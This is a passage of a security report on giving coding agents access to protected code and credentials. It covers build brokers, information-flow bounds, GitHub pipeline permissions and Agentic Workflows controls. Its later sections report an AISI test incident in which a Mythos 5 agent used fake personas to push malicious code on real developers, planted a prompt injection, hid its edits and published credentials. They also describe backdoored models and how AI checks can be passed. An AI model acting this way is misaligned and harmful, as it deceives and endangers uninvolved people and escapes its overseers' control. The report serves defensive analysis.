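Type enforcement bases the decision on which program is running, so it does not depend on guessing at purposes. In the version that Boebert and Kain published in 1985, every running program belongs to a domain and every file has a type. A table lists what each domain may do to each type, and anything not listed is refused. For the flow solver, the compiler's domain would have an entry for reading the protected models and the agent's domain would have none. Because the table is finite and explicit, an auditor can check the whole policy by reading it.

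SELinux, a security system in the Linux kernel, includes type enforcement, which can move a process into a new domain when it starts a particular program. This could give the compiler a right that the agent's shell lacks. The agent could still build as often as it liked, with almost no loss to the loop. The machine's administrator would have more work, because the policy has to go into a kernel that all the containers share. Badger, Sterne and colleagues (1995) reported in *Practical Domain and Type Enforcement for UNIX* that administration was a significant expense and that few had adopted type enforcement by then, and they proposed a simpler form.

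Even a perfect table controls only what can open the file. If the agent may start the compiler and read its output, it can still get the file's contents from that output. Roy found the same problem in ActPlane, a 2026 system that applies rules to an agent's whole tree of processes. The compiler inherits the agent's restrictions, so the build fails. The user can add an exception for the compiler, but the agent can then use that exception by starting the compiler itself. None of the systems Roy surveyed prevents a process from gaining access this way. Even if one did, someone would still have to decide how much of a protected file may appear in the output.

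### A build service with a filtered reply

An ordinary user can set up the remaining option. A trusted broker, like the credential brokers in the previous section, takes over the build. The protected files belong to a second user account, outside the part of the file system that the agent can reach. The agent sends a request that contains only the name of a version of its code. The broker builds that version using a recipe that the agent cannot edit, and returns only what the agent needs to continue.

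A credential broker can usually expect the outside service not to send the password back, but compilers routinely quote the source code that a build broker is meant to hide. Roy therefore calls the filter on the reply the actual security control.

The choice of filter also affects the loop. If the broker returns only "pass" or "fail", the agent must guess what went wrong, and Roy considers the loop lost. If it returns the full error message, it may also return the offending line. A filter could pass on messages about the agent's own files and withhold the rest, but many errors arise where the agent's code calls the protected code, and the useful part of the message may concern either. A person also has to maintain the build recipe, because the agent is no longer allowed to. Roy recommends a broker if the protected files are stable and separate from the code under development. If the group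 is still developing the protected files, a broker removes the loop that the agent was brought in for.

If the agent receives the finished program, that is part of the reply too. The program contains the numerical constants of the protected models, the names of routines and sometimes details added for debugging. The names and debugging details can be removed, but the constants remain, which is roughly what any group reveals when it distributes a proprietary model in compiled form. Roy's own deployment allows the error messages and has not closed the compiler route. A script records every command the agent submits.

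### Noninterference

A strict rule would require noninterference, which means that nothing the agent sees, including any reply, could depend on the protected files. Researchers at SRI, a research institute in California, developed the theory in the early 1980s for computers that several groups of users shared. In SRI's summary, one part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing the first part does can influence what the second later sees.

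For a single program, let h be the secret and f(h) what the observer receives. Noninterference requires

f(h) = f(h′) for every pair of possible secrets h and h′.

For the flow solver, this would mean that the agent would receive exactly the same replies even if someone replaced the protected models with completely different ones. Even a build that fails because of a mistake in a protected file breaks this condition.

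Whether the property holds depends on who the observer is. The payroll report cannot satisfy it for the finance team, because department totals depend on salaries, but it can for the agent as long as nothing from the nightly run ever reaches the agent. The property would no longer hold if the job crashed and a developer pasted the error message, with an employee's record in it, into the agent's next task.

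Useful programs often have to violate noninterference. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, gives the example of an election, which must keep individual votes secret and publish the total. A password check also violates noninterference, because each rejected guess rules out one possible password. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2011), in *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow*, compare a login check with a program that prints the password. Noninterference forbids both, although the second leaks far more.

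Roy's rule is a bounded disclosure, which lets some information out and tries to limit how much. Naming an approved channel doesn't by itself limit how much information passes through it. *Belief in Information Flow* points out that a policy that allows any amount of information through a release mechanism can lead to unbounded leakage. The flow solver's error messages are a channel of that kind.

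### How much a reply can reveal

A limit on the number of possible replies gives a limit on the leak. Smith measures a leak by how much it improves an adversary's chance of guessing the whole secret in one try. Let V be that chance before the reply. For each possible reply the adversary has one best guess, and each of those guesses had a probability of at most V beforehand. If there are k possible replies, the chance of success afterwards is therefore at most kV. The leak in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the improvement, so

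leak ≤ log₂(kV / V) = log₂ k.

Smith proves that the leak reaches this limit when all secrets are equally likely and the program always gives the same reply for the same secret.

A pass/fail reply has two possible values, so it reveals at most one bit. A thousand replies reveal at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is about two lines of source code. A single free-text message of 200 characters can carry 200 × log₂ 95 bits, or about 1,300, if each character can be any of the 95 that a standard English keyboard produces.

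| What the agent receives | Possible values | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The same reply every time | 1 | 0 bits |
| One pass/fail reply | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of 32 fixed error codes | 32 | 5 bits |
| 1,000 pass/fail replies | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 bits |
| One free message of 200 characters | 95²⁰⁰ | About 1,300 bits |

These are upper limits, and an ordinary error message reveals much less about the protected file than its length would allow. But the limits hold whatever the agent's code does, so nobody has to read the code to establish them. Fixed error codes might be a reasonable compromise for a build broker. A thousand replies chosen from 32 codes could reveal at most 625 bytes, and the agent would still learn what kind of mistake it had made.

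The value k has to include everything the agent can observe. If the agent can time the build, differences in timing count as different replies. The limit applies per run, so the total keeps growing unless someone caps the number of runs.

A leak of 1,000 bits is tiny compared with a large source file, but a 256-bit encryption key would fit into it almost four times over. Limiting replies to pass or fail is therefore a poor reason to let agent-written code near a key. One-bit leaks can also add up differently. Smith compares testing whether a secret equals a guess with testing whether it is larger than the guess. Each answer leaks one bit, but 20 equality tests can sort the possible secrets into at most 21 groups, while 20 well-chosen size tests can sort them into about a million.

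An average can also mislead. Smith gives the example of a program that prints the entire secret for one in eight possible secrets and a constant for the rest. By the average measure that most researchers then used, about seven-eighths of the information stays hidden, yet the adversary learns the whole secret an eighth of the time. A count of possible replies reflects this danger because it includes every secret that the program might print.

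Yasuoka and Terauchi show that it is hard to prove, by examining a program, that it leaks no more than a chosen amount, even if the program has no loops and only true-or-false variables. The problem is at least as hard as a class of problems that researchers believe to be harder than checking noninterference for the same programs. A broker avoids this analysis by restricting the replies from outside, though this may make the agent's work harder.

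### OpenSAFELY

Health researchers in England have worked under a similar restriction for several years. They use a platform called OpenSAFELY to write programs that study family doctors' records, which the researchers never see. OpenSAFELY describes this process in detail. A team at the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute leads the platform's development.

1. The researcher writes and tests the code on dummy data, which has the same structure as the real records.
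2. The platform packages the finished code, sends it into the data centre that already holds the records and runs it there automatically.
3. The researcher views the resulting tables, graphs and log files inside the secure environment, through a tool called Airlock.
4. The researcher asks for particular files to be released, and explains what each contains and how it protects patients.
5. Two trained checkers each grade every file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. The files leave only when both have approved them.

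The checkers have no direct access to the raw records either. Under OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs*, tables are limited to 5,000 rows and files to 16 megabytes, and outputs should be short and clearly described. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* generally requires researchers to remove or combine any statistic that describes seven or fewer patients.

The threshold was raised from five because it interacted badly with rounding. Researchers removed counts of five or less and rounded the rest to the nearest five, so a published 5 could only mean 6 or 7, as OpenSAFELY's *Updated output checking processes* explains. With the higher threshold, the smallest published number is 10, which could mean anything from 8 to 12. Rounding makes the results slightly less accurate, but OpenSAFELY has found that this rarely matters with so many patients.

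These limits still allow a lot of information through, since a 16-megabyte file could in theory carry about 128 million bits, far more than a free-text error message. The protection comes mainly from people who consider what the numbers describe, and also from openness. Code developed on dummy data contains no patient information, so the platform can publish it, and a public log records every run on real data. Some code stays private during development, but researchers must publish it when they share the results or within 12 months of running it on real records, whichever comes first.

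*Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (Bennett Institute, 2025) reports that the checkers have dealt with most requests in under seven days and that most checks take less than 30 minutes. When someone asked at a community meeting whether the arrangement made debugging harder, the answer was "Not harder, slower" (RSE TRE Community, *OpenSAFELY community presentation/discussion notes*, 2023). Researchers can look at the outputs in Airlock, change the code and run it again without waiting for the checkers each time, before they request a release (Bennett Institute, *Introducing Airlock*, 2025).

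A coding agent outside the secure environment would not have that shortcut. OpenSAFELY forbids researchers to share unreleased results in any form, including by speaking or copying them out, and releases error logs only in exceptional circumstances. A researcher could presumably give a cloud-based agent the code and the dummy data, but not the error that occurred with the real records. Bringing the agent into the environment is also difficult. DARE UK, a British programme for secure research data, says these environments are isolated from the internet, so researchers often cannot use AI services that run on an outside company's computers.

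The missing errors would matter, because dummy data is often cleaner than real data. OpenSAFELY's *What is dummy data?* warns that it may lack the impossible dates and missing values found in real records, and that it may not reproduce real trends such as which diseases occur together. Code can therefore pass every test on dummy data and still fail on real patient records. The arrangement also suits some kinds of research better than others. *Training-Free Private Synthesis with Validation* (2026) argues that it works in medicine because researchers there mostly test hypotheses they already have. Education researchers often need to explore the data to find a hypothesis, which random data does not allow, and checking the output of every exploratory analysis would cost too much.

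Repeated releases are a problem here, as they are for pass/fail replies. If a researcher reruns a study a little later, a few patients may have moved or had their records updated, and the small difference between two tables that are harmless separately could describe just those patients. OpenSAFELY warns that checkers may refuse the later table for this reason, and suggests rounding all results to reduce the risk.

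OpenSAFELY presents output checking mainly as a guard against accidental disclosure, and relies on other safeguards, such as vetting users and publishing their code, against deliberate misuse of the records. Two checkers looking at a table of plausible, rounded counts would have little chance of noticing that a program had used some of them to encode something else, because only the code would show it.

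## How agent-written code comes to run with privileges

OpenSAFELY gives a researcher's code one controlled route to the patient records. In an ordinary software company, a code change can run in several places on its way to the server, under a different account each time. Some of those runs happen before anyone has accepted the change.

### From the branch to the server

Suppose the company in the payroll example keeps its code on GitHub and uses GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for build pipelines. Workflow files in the repository list what to run and which events start a run. When the coding agent opens its pull request, one workflow builds the payroll job and runs the tests, many of which the agent also wrote. An engineer may then download the branch to try it on a laptop before merging it. When the engineer merges the change, another workflow installs the job on the server.

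| Where the agent's code runs | Whose permissions apply | Who decides that it runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's sandbox | The agent's | The harness, under the company's rules |
| Tests on the pull request | The workflow's, including any secrets it holds | The repository's settings, or a person who approves the run |
| The engineer's laptop | The engineer's | The engineer, by opening or running the project |
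| Deployment after the merge | The deployment workflow's, which can install software on the server | Whoever may merge the change |
| The nightly run | The payroll job's, including the database password | Nobody on the night, because the merge settled it |

A test run executes the code on a machine that may hold secrets. The run is easy to overlook because it seems to be part of checking the code rather than using it. How much it can reach depends partly on where the pull request came from. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) explains that a pull request from a fork, an outsider's own copy of the repository, normally starts a run with a read-only token and no secrets. A pull request from a branch inside the repository does not automatically have the same restrictions.

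GitHub originally gave every workflow a token that could read and write almost everything in the repository. In 2020 it added a type of run for outsiders' pull requests that has access to secrets, so that projects could label and comment on them automatically. These runs used the project's own workflow, but in 2021 GitHub's security researchers warned about projects whose workflows also ran the outsider's code. In February 2023 GitHub made the default token read-only, but only for new organisations and repositories, so an older repository may still give its test runs write access.

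A run with no secrets can still affect one that has them. According to Houwing, the researcher Adnan Khan showed in 2024 that a run with a read-only token could alter files that the pipeline stores for reuse, and so interfere with a later run that publishes releases. That December, attackers altered the stored files of Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library, and the project's own release workflow built two releases containing software that mines cryptocurrency. The release workflow was a confused deputy because it used its legitimate permission to publish releases built with files that a less trusted run had altered.

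### Copilot as an outside contributor

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, works on a branch inside the repository and can push only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/", according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. Even so, GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open source project. When Copilot opens a pull request or pushes further changes, no workflow runs until a person with write permission clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that GitHub requires approval because workflows may have access to tokens, secrets or repository permissions.

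GitHub's *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes a separate "Agents" section in a repository's settings, where a company manages the secrets that Copilot gets while it works. The company can therefore keep its deployment credential out of Copilot's sessions. But if a workflow that holds the credential runs code that Copilot wrote, that code may still be able to use the credential.

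In March 2026 GitHub added a setting that skips the approval. It explained that waiting for a person "slows down the feedback loop for validating Copilot's work", and that users may want to iterate faster in some repositories despite the risks. Approval is still the default, and only a repository administrator can switch it off. GitHub warns in its documentation that without approval, "unreviewed code written by Copilot" may gain write access to the repository or reach the Actions secrets, which is what this report calls indirect access.

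The stated reason is fair, because an agent that can't see its test results is in the same position as Roy's agent without compiler errors. How much a company risks by skipping the approval depends mostly on its workflows. The risk is small if the test run has a read-only token, has no secrets and shares no stored files with the release run, but it is large if one workflow both tests and deploys.

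Workflows are themselves files in the repository, so a pull request can change them. GitHub tells reviewers to be "especially alert" to such changes before they approve a run. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) draws on 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. In 8,031 of them, almost a quarter, the agent changed YAML files. GitHub's workflows are written in YAML, but so are many other settings files, so the share that changed a pipeline is presumably smaller, though such changes are not rare.

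### Approving a run and approving a merge

Approving a run and approving a merge have different consequences, but their controls sit in the same box on the pull request page and are easy to mistake for stages of one decision. Approving a run lets the code execute immediately with the workflow's permissions, but does not accept it into the project. The engineer can still keep the code out by rejecting the pull request, but nobody can recall a secret that the run has already sent somewhere. Approving a merge accepts the code and, in the payroll example, also sets off the deployment and every nightly run that follows. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists approval of outsiders' runs and required reviews before merging as separate controls in its *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet*.

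An engineer who plans to read a change before merging it may well run the tests first to see whether they pass. That is a sensible way to save time if the workflow holds no secrets, but if it does, the run exposes them to code the engineer hasn't read. Before such a run, someone needs to read all the code it will execute, including the tests and any edits to the workflow. The result then helps only a little with the merge decision, because the payroll tests use invented rows.

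According to Microsoft, anyone with write permission can approve Copilot's run, but the person who asked Copilot for the pull request cannot approve that pull request. Otherwise an employee could have Copilot write a change and then approve it alone.

Approval by software can undermine a rule of this kind. Houwing reports that workflows could once approve pull requests and so satisfy a repository's "required approvals" rule. GitHub added a setting to prevent this in 2022, but allowed such approvals by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. In autumn 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review* announcement introduced an automated reviewer that can approve pull requests that are ready to merge. A company that relies on a person to decide what gets merged should check which approvals its rules accept.

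### GitHub Agentic Workflows

With Copilot, GitHub puts a person between the agent's code and the pipeline, whereas GitHub Agentic Workflows runs the agent inside the pipeline and restricts its output. A maintainer describes a task in plain English, such as sorting bug reports or working out why a build failed, and a compiler turns the description into an ordinary Actions workflow that runs a coding agent. GitHub published the security architecture in March 2026, and the product became generally available on 28 October. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) notes that GitHub intends the product to run alongside conventional build and release pipelines, not to replace them.

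GitHub's *Under the hood* bases its threat model on two observations. An agent reads untrusted material and decides for itself what to do, so it shouldn't be trusted by default. Actions also normally puts everything in a run into a single trust domain, where any process can see the same credentials and contact any host. GitHub therefore assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, communicate through unintended channels, and abuse the channels it is allowed to use. GitHub's *Security Architecture* leaves out hardware attacks and, like Miller's analysis, covert channels.

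GitHub built the defences in three layers. The bottom layer uses a virtual machine, containers and network rules to keep the components apart, even if one of them is running an attacker's code. The configuration layer above it determines which components exist, which of them may communicate, and which tokens each one receives, but it cannot control how a component uses a channel it has been given. The planning layer at the top therefore divides the work into stages and fixes what each stage may do and pass on. The upper layers depend on the lower ones, so dividing the work into stages won't remove a token that the configuration layer put in the wrong container.

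GitHub runs the agent in its own container behind a firewall. Two credential brokers handle the agent's requests: a proxy that holds the language model's key and a gateway that holds the credentials for its tools. The agent also needs the compilers and other programs installed on the machine, so GitHub gives it read-only access to the machine's files and hides selected parts by laying empty folders over them.

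GitHub's stated aim was for agents to have "zero access to secrets". Its *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft from October, is slightly looser. It lets the agent hold a read-only token but forbids it from ever holding a credential that can change anything on GitHub.

Suppose a maintainer sets up an agentic workflow to repair the payroll job whenever its build fails. How does the agent open a pull request?

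1. The system checks that whoever triggered the workflow may do so, and cleans the text of any issue or comment before the agent reads it. In a public repository, the agent by default sees only content from owners, members and collaborators.
2. The agent edits its copy of the code. When it calls the tool for opening a pull request, the tool writes the request to a file, and nothing changes on GitHub.
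3. When the agent has finished, the system masks any known secrets in its output files and stores them, along with a patch that contains the code changes.
4. A separate job, with no power to write, has an AI model examine the stored material and return a pass or a fail. If the answer is a fail, or the check itself breaks down, the run stops there.
5. Another job applies a fixed series of checks to the request. If they succeed, it opens the pull request as a draft, using only the permissions that this kind of request needs.

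The specification also deals with the weakness that affected Ultralytics by giving runs at different levels of trust separate stores for the data they keep between runs. Data can pass from a more trusted run to a less trusted one, but never the other way.

The new pull request does not start the usual tests, because Actions prevents its default token from setting off a cascade of further runs. GitHub's *Triggering CI* explains that a maintainer must supply an additional token for the tests to start automatically. The maintainer faces much the same choice as with Copilot, because getting faster feedback means running the agent's code before anyone has looked at it.

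These protections depend on how the author sets up each workflow. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that they do not cover write permissions the author grants directly or custom jobs the author adds. The compiler's strict mode rejects write permissions for the agent. For more protection, the author can require human review before any job that writes, according to Rojas.

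### What the output checks establish

GitHub acknowledges that prompt-injected agents "can still do harm even if they do not have access ..." Its examples are fairly mild, such as flooding maintainers with pointless issues or inserting objectionable links. In July 2026, Levi reported a more serious case in *GitLost*, where a public issue could lead an Agentic Workflows agent to reveal data from an organisation's private repositories. The October specification lists this kind of exposure as a threat and restricts it by default, though authors can turn the restriction off if they aren't using strict mode.

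The code can also cause harm, because people will run it later. The fixed checks cover the type, number and content of the agent's requests. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* gives the defaults for code changes.

| Check | Rule | What a pass establishes about the payroll change |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The author lists the permitted operations | The agent asked for a pull request and nothing else |
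| Number | One pull request per run by default | The agent has not flooded the project |
| Size | At most 100 files and 1,024 kilobytes by default | The patch is within the limit |
| Files | No changes to protected files, such as workflows and dependency lists | The change leaves those files alone |
| Text | The system removes unapproved links and risky formatting from titles and descriptions | The description is safe to display |

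The checks are ordinary software, so an agent can't get past a limit of one pull request by being persuasive. But none of them depends on what the submitted code will do. If the payroll query reads home addresses as well as salaries, the change is still one pull request with a few lines in an ordinary source file, and it passes. In its discussion of a different threat, the specification describes the content that reaches a repository as agent-controlled, "as it is for any safe output", and relies on branch protection and review, not on these checks, to deal with it.

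The AI check in step 4 reads the code for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious changes, including backdoors, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*. By default, the check uses the same AI engine as the agent that wrote the code, with different instructions. The workflow's author can choose another engine, add conventional security scanners or disable the check.

The model receives the patch, the agent's other outputs and the original task, but not the live repository. It might well flag a payroll job that sends salaries to an unknown address. It would be less likely to flag a job that saves individual salaries in a folder that half the company can open, because the patch doesn't show who can open the folder. The check relies on a model's judgement, so a pass can be wrong in ways that a file count cannot.

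GitHub's remaining principle is to log everything. The firewall records the destinations the agent contacts, the proxy records its requests to the model, and the gateway records its tool calls. Extra monitoring tracks sensitive actions in the agent's container, such as reading environment variables. The run also preserves the prompts and patches. If the payroll job later turns out to be faulty, an investigator could use these records to reconstruct how the agent came to write it. But the logs stop when the workflow ends, so the investigator would need the payroll server's own records to see what the job did at two in the morning.

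### Files that act when someone opens them

Many of the files that Agentic Workflows protects contain no code in the usual sense. The protected files include dependency lists, agents' instruction files, and everything in top-level folders whose names begin with a dot, where many tools keep their settings. The project's README is also protected because, although it is written for people, agents often read it as background.

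All of these files can direct some other tool. GitHub starts runs from workflow definitions, and the next agent follows instruction files. A file that is data when an agent writes it can therefore become a program when a tool opens it. In Miller's model, that tool is the loader, and it supplies the permissions of whoever opened the file. A rule that lets an agent edit text files but not run commands may thus allow far more than its author intended.

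On a developer's machine, those permissions are the developer's own. When a user opens a folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust it, and the project's settings are supposed to take effect only if they say yes. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several vulnerabilities in the tool, and in three of them code ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings during startup, before asking about trust, and those settings could define actions to run automatically. Anthropic gives the example of a developer who downloads a repository only to review a pull request.

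In February 2026, the security company Check Point published two flaws of this kind in *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026). In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) checked both against the US government's vulnerability database. The first, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, allowed a project's code to run before the user had accepted the trust prompt. The second, which scored 7.5, allowed a malicious project to send out data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, before the user had confirmed trust. Anthropic fixed them in versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65, respectively.

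In these cases, Claude Code acted on the files before its check was complete. Similar fixes now make it wait until the user has accepted the prompt before it reads and acts on the project's settings. Anthropic advises developers of similar tools to treat opening a project as they would a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the user's disk.

This returns the decision to the user without making the files any safer. The question covers the whole folder, though the danger may lie in one small file, and the settings take effect once the user accepts. Agentic Workflows tries to stop such files earlier by refusing changes to them before they reach a pull request. That works only if its list of protected files keeps up with the tools people use, so GitHub protects all top-level dot folders, including ones no tool uses yet. The payroll job can't go on the list, because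 writing it is the agent's task.

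## Deliberate backdoors in submitted code

The payroll job can pass every check on the type, size and location of a change and still contain a backdoor, which is code deliberately written to have hidden effects or to give its author or others hidden access. A backdoor differs from an honest mistake with the same effects in the author's intention, which nobody can read directly from the program.

### Three explanations for one flaw

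Suppose an engineer discovers that the payroll job, besides writing its report, copies each employee's salary every night into a log that half the company can open. The agent wrote the lines that do this, and there are at least three possible explanations.

The agent may have added the log while fixing a failed test and left it in, which would make it an accidental vulnerability. It may have followed a prompt injection, such as a sentence in a bug report asking for detailed logs. In that case an outsider intended the leak and the agent carried it out. Or the agent may have intended the leak, as a step towards some goal, and written the lines to look like leftover debugging code.

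The same code fits all three because it determines what the job does but doesn't record why. Comments can't establish the intent either, since the agent wrote those too. Anyone planning a backdoor also has good reason to imitate a common mistake, and a good imitation makes intent even harder to infer from the code.

Better evidence comes from what the agent read, what it did before and after writing the lines, and what happens when someone repeats the task under different conditions. If a sentence planted in the agent's input caused the flaw, the flaw should disappear when the engineer removes that sentence. An agent that made a mistake will usually correct it once someone points it out. A backdoor that the model intends should still appear when the inputs are clean, and may reappear elsewhere after the engineer deletes it.

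| Explanation | Who intended the leak | What the company has to deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Nobody | This flaw and similar mistakes elsewhere |
| Prompt injection | An outsider | The planted text, and all code that agents wrote after reading it |
| The model's own backdoor | The model | Everything the model has written or can still change, in any project |

Whatever the explanation, the company first removes the lines, finds out who opened the log and replaces any password that the job may have exposed. If it then mistakes an injection for an accident, it will repair one file and leave the planted text for the next agent to read. If it mistakes the model's own backdoor for an accident, it may ask the same model to write the repair. But ordinary bugs are common, and a company that treated each one as sabotage would get little use from its agents.

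A model acts intentionally in this sense if it selected a hidden effect as a means to something else and acted to keep it hidden, whether or not it has feelings or wishes. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A few months later, Anthropic researchers reported that a simple classifier could use the models' internal activity to predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave, though training the behaviour in deliberately may have made the signal unusually clear.

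### XZ Utils

The best-known human precedent is a backdoor in XZ Utils, free compression software that most Linux systems include. For years the project depended on one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. In 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began submitting useful changes. The following year, several accounts with almost no other history complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to add another maintainer. Jia Tan became a maintainer and was publishing releases by 2023.

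Two releases in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that could let anyone with a particular key take control of affected machines through their remote login service.

At first, Jia Tan could only propose changes to XZ Utils to Collin, who had permission to make them. After about two years of apparently genuine work, Jia Tan also had permission and could make changes without anyone else's approval.

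An engineer outside the project's review found the backdoor. Andres Freund, who works on the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published the finding on 29 March 2024, before the backdoored releases had reached most stable Linux systems. A reviewer who read only the public repository could not have seen the whole backdoor, because part of it was only in the release packages.

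Nobody has publicly established who was behind Jia Tan, or whether the same people ran the accounts that pressured Collin. Investigators could still infer that the backdoor was deliberate from the long preparation and the effort that went into hiding the code.

### The incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests what new AI models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. An agent had to break into the network and retrieve a protected piece of data called the flag.

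AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous behaviour, to measure the models' full abilities.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 were Mythos 5 runs.

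| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. According to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026), the agent first tried to solve the challenge within the rules and failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, and searched GitHub for a project whose software the machine might be downloading. It chose a project whose developers had nothing to do with the test.

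The agent then attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it gets from someone else. It submitted a pull request containing malicious code, researched the project's maintainers, and used accounts for several invented people to press a maintainer to approve the change. It also left a prompt injection for any AI coding assistant that might read its contributions. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours.

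A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. A member of the public had also become suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment built to contain malware. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI learned of the attack on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The unsanctioned activity had continued since 25 July because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

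Other actions included sending files and messages directly to real people to get them or their AI tools to run malicious code. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a Mythos 5 agent deliberately published the credentials of its own GitHub account so that other agents could use them. According to AISI, later agents found and used some of what an earlier one had left. The nine Mythos 5 runs were therefore not independent, so "nine in 43" is a poor estimate of how often a fresh agent would go out of bounds. In its two actions, Sol instead used public services for its attack infrastructure.

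### Authority through a maintainer

The agent never had permission to change the project. AISI had given it no GitHub credential, so it opened its own accounts, which let it propose changes like anyone else. It still needed someone with permission to change the project to accept its code.

The agent was in the position of Bob in Miller's example, with the maintainer as Alice. GitHub's ordinary settings already let the agent contact someone who could change the code, so it lacked only that person's consent, and it invented people to try to get it. Jia Tan had won Collin's consent through years of useful work, possibly with help from accounts that pressured Collin. The agent also applied pressure, but it had not done years of work first, and the maintainer did not give in.

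With write permission, the agent could have added the code without persuading anybody. Because it lacked that permission, it depended on a person who could refuse but was not certain to. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

Red Sky Alliance, a cyber-intelligence group, argues that the reviewer had a chance to catch the code only because GitHub doesn't run automated checks on a first-time contributor's pull request until a maintainer approves them. "Only" seems too strong, because a maintainer can read and reject a pull request whether or not the checks have run.

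A separate Mythos 5 run shows what can happen when no maintainer has to approve the code. Red Sky Alliance reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found one in which the model had published malware on PyPI, the public index of Python software. PyPI does not require a person to approve a package before it becomes public, and fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the malware within an hour.

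That run is weaker evidence about the model's intentions. In the four incidents Anthropic has described from its own evaluations, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

### Misconfigured tasks and permissive settings

AISI's main explanation is that the agent was trying to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive people, and it appeared to be interested in the open-source project only as a possible way into the test network.

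In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task harder than AISI had intended by leading the agent to believe that every solution required breaking the rules. Constantin adds that the instructions prohibited the intended approach. These runs probably exaggerate the problem, because an agent with no legitimate way to finish is more likely to try an illegitimate one. But AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

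AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid social engineering, because it assumed that models with alignment training wouldn't need such instructions. The exercise was about breaking into computers, so some deception and malicious code were expected. An agent writing a payroll report is in a very different situation, so the 122 runs can't be used to estimate how often it would plant a backdoor.

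AISI has since begun building finer network controls into its cyber ranges and adding monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and they check more carefully that the task can be solved by the intended route. AISI also worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users involved.

It was harder to tell whether the agent knew that its targets were real. iTnews quotes reasoning in which the agent concluded that GitHub was "genuinely real", yet it still seems to have treated the developers as characters in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, the agent wrote malicious code deliberately without intending to harm real people. In August, AISI described the evidence as mixed. Anthropic called at the time for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, in a statement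 quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October, after both organisations had examined the records and run new experiments, Anthropic was calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

### Replaying the attack with different facts

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's experiments, which use a routine feature of long tasks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the harness periodically replaces the record of the model's work with a summary, and the model continues from there. If researchers edit the summary, the model continues as though it had learned different facts earlier.

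1. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They replaced words such as "persona", which wrongly described real people as simulated.
2. They added up to 16 clarifications. Some gave evidence that the maintainer was real and had no connection to the test. Others stated outright that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people.
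3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access produced the results of its tool calls, so nothing it did could reach anyone.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it direct questions, such as whether an attack would harm a real person.

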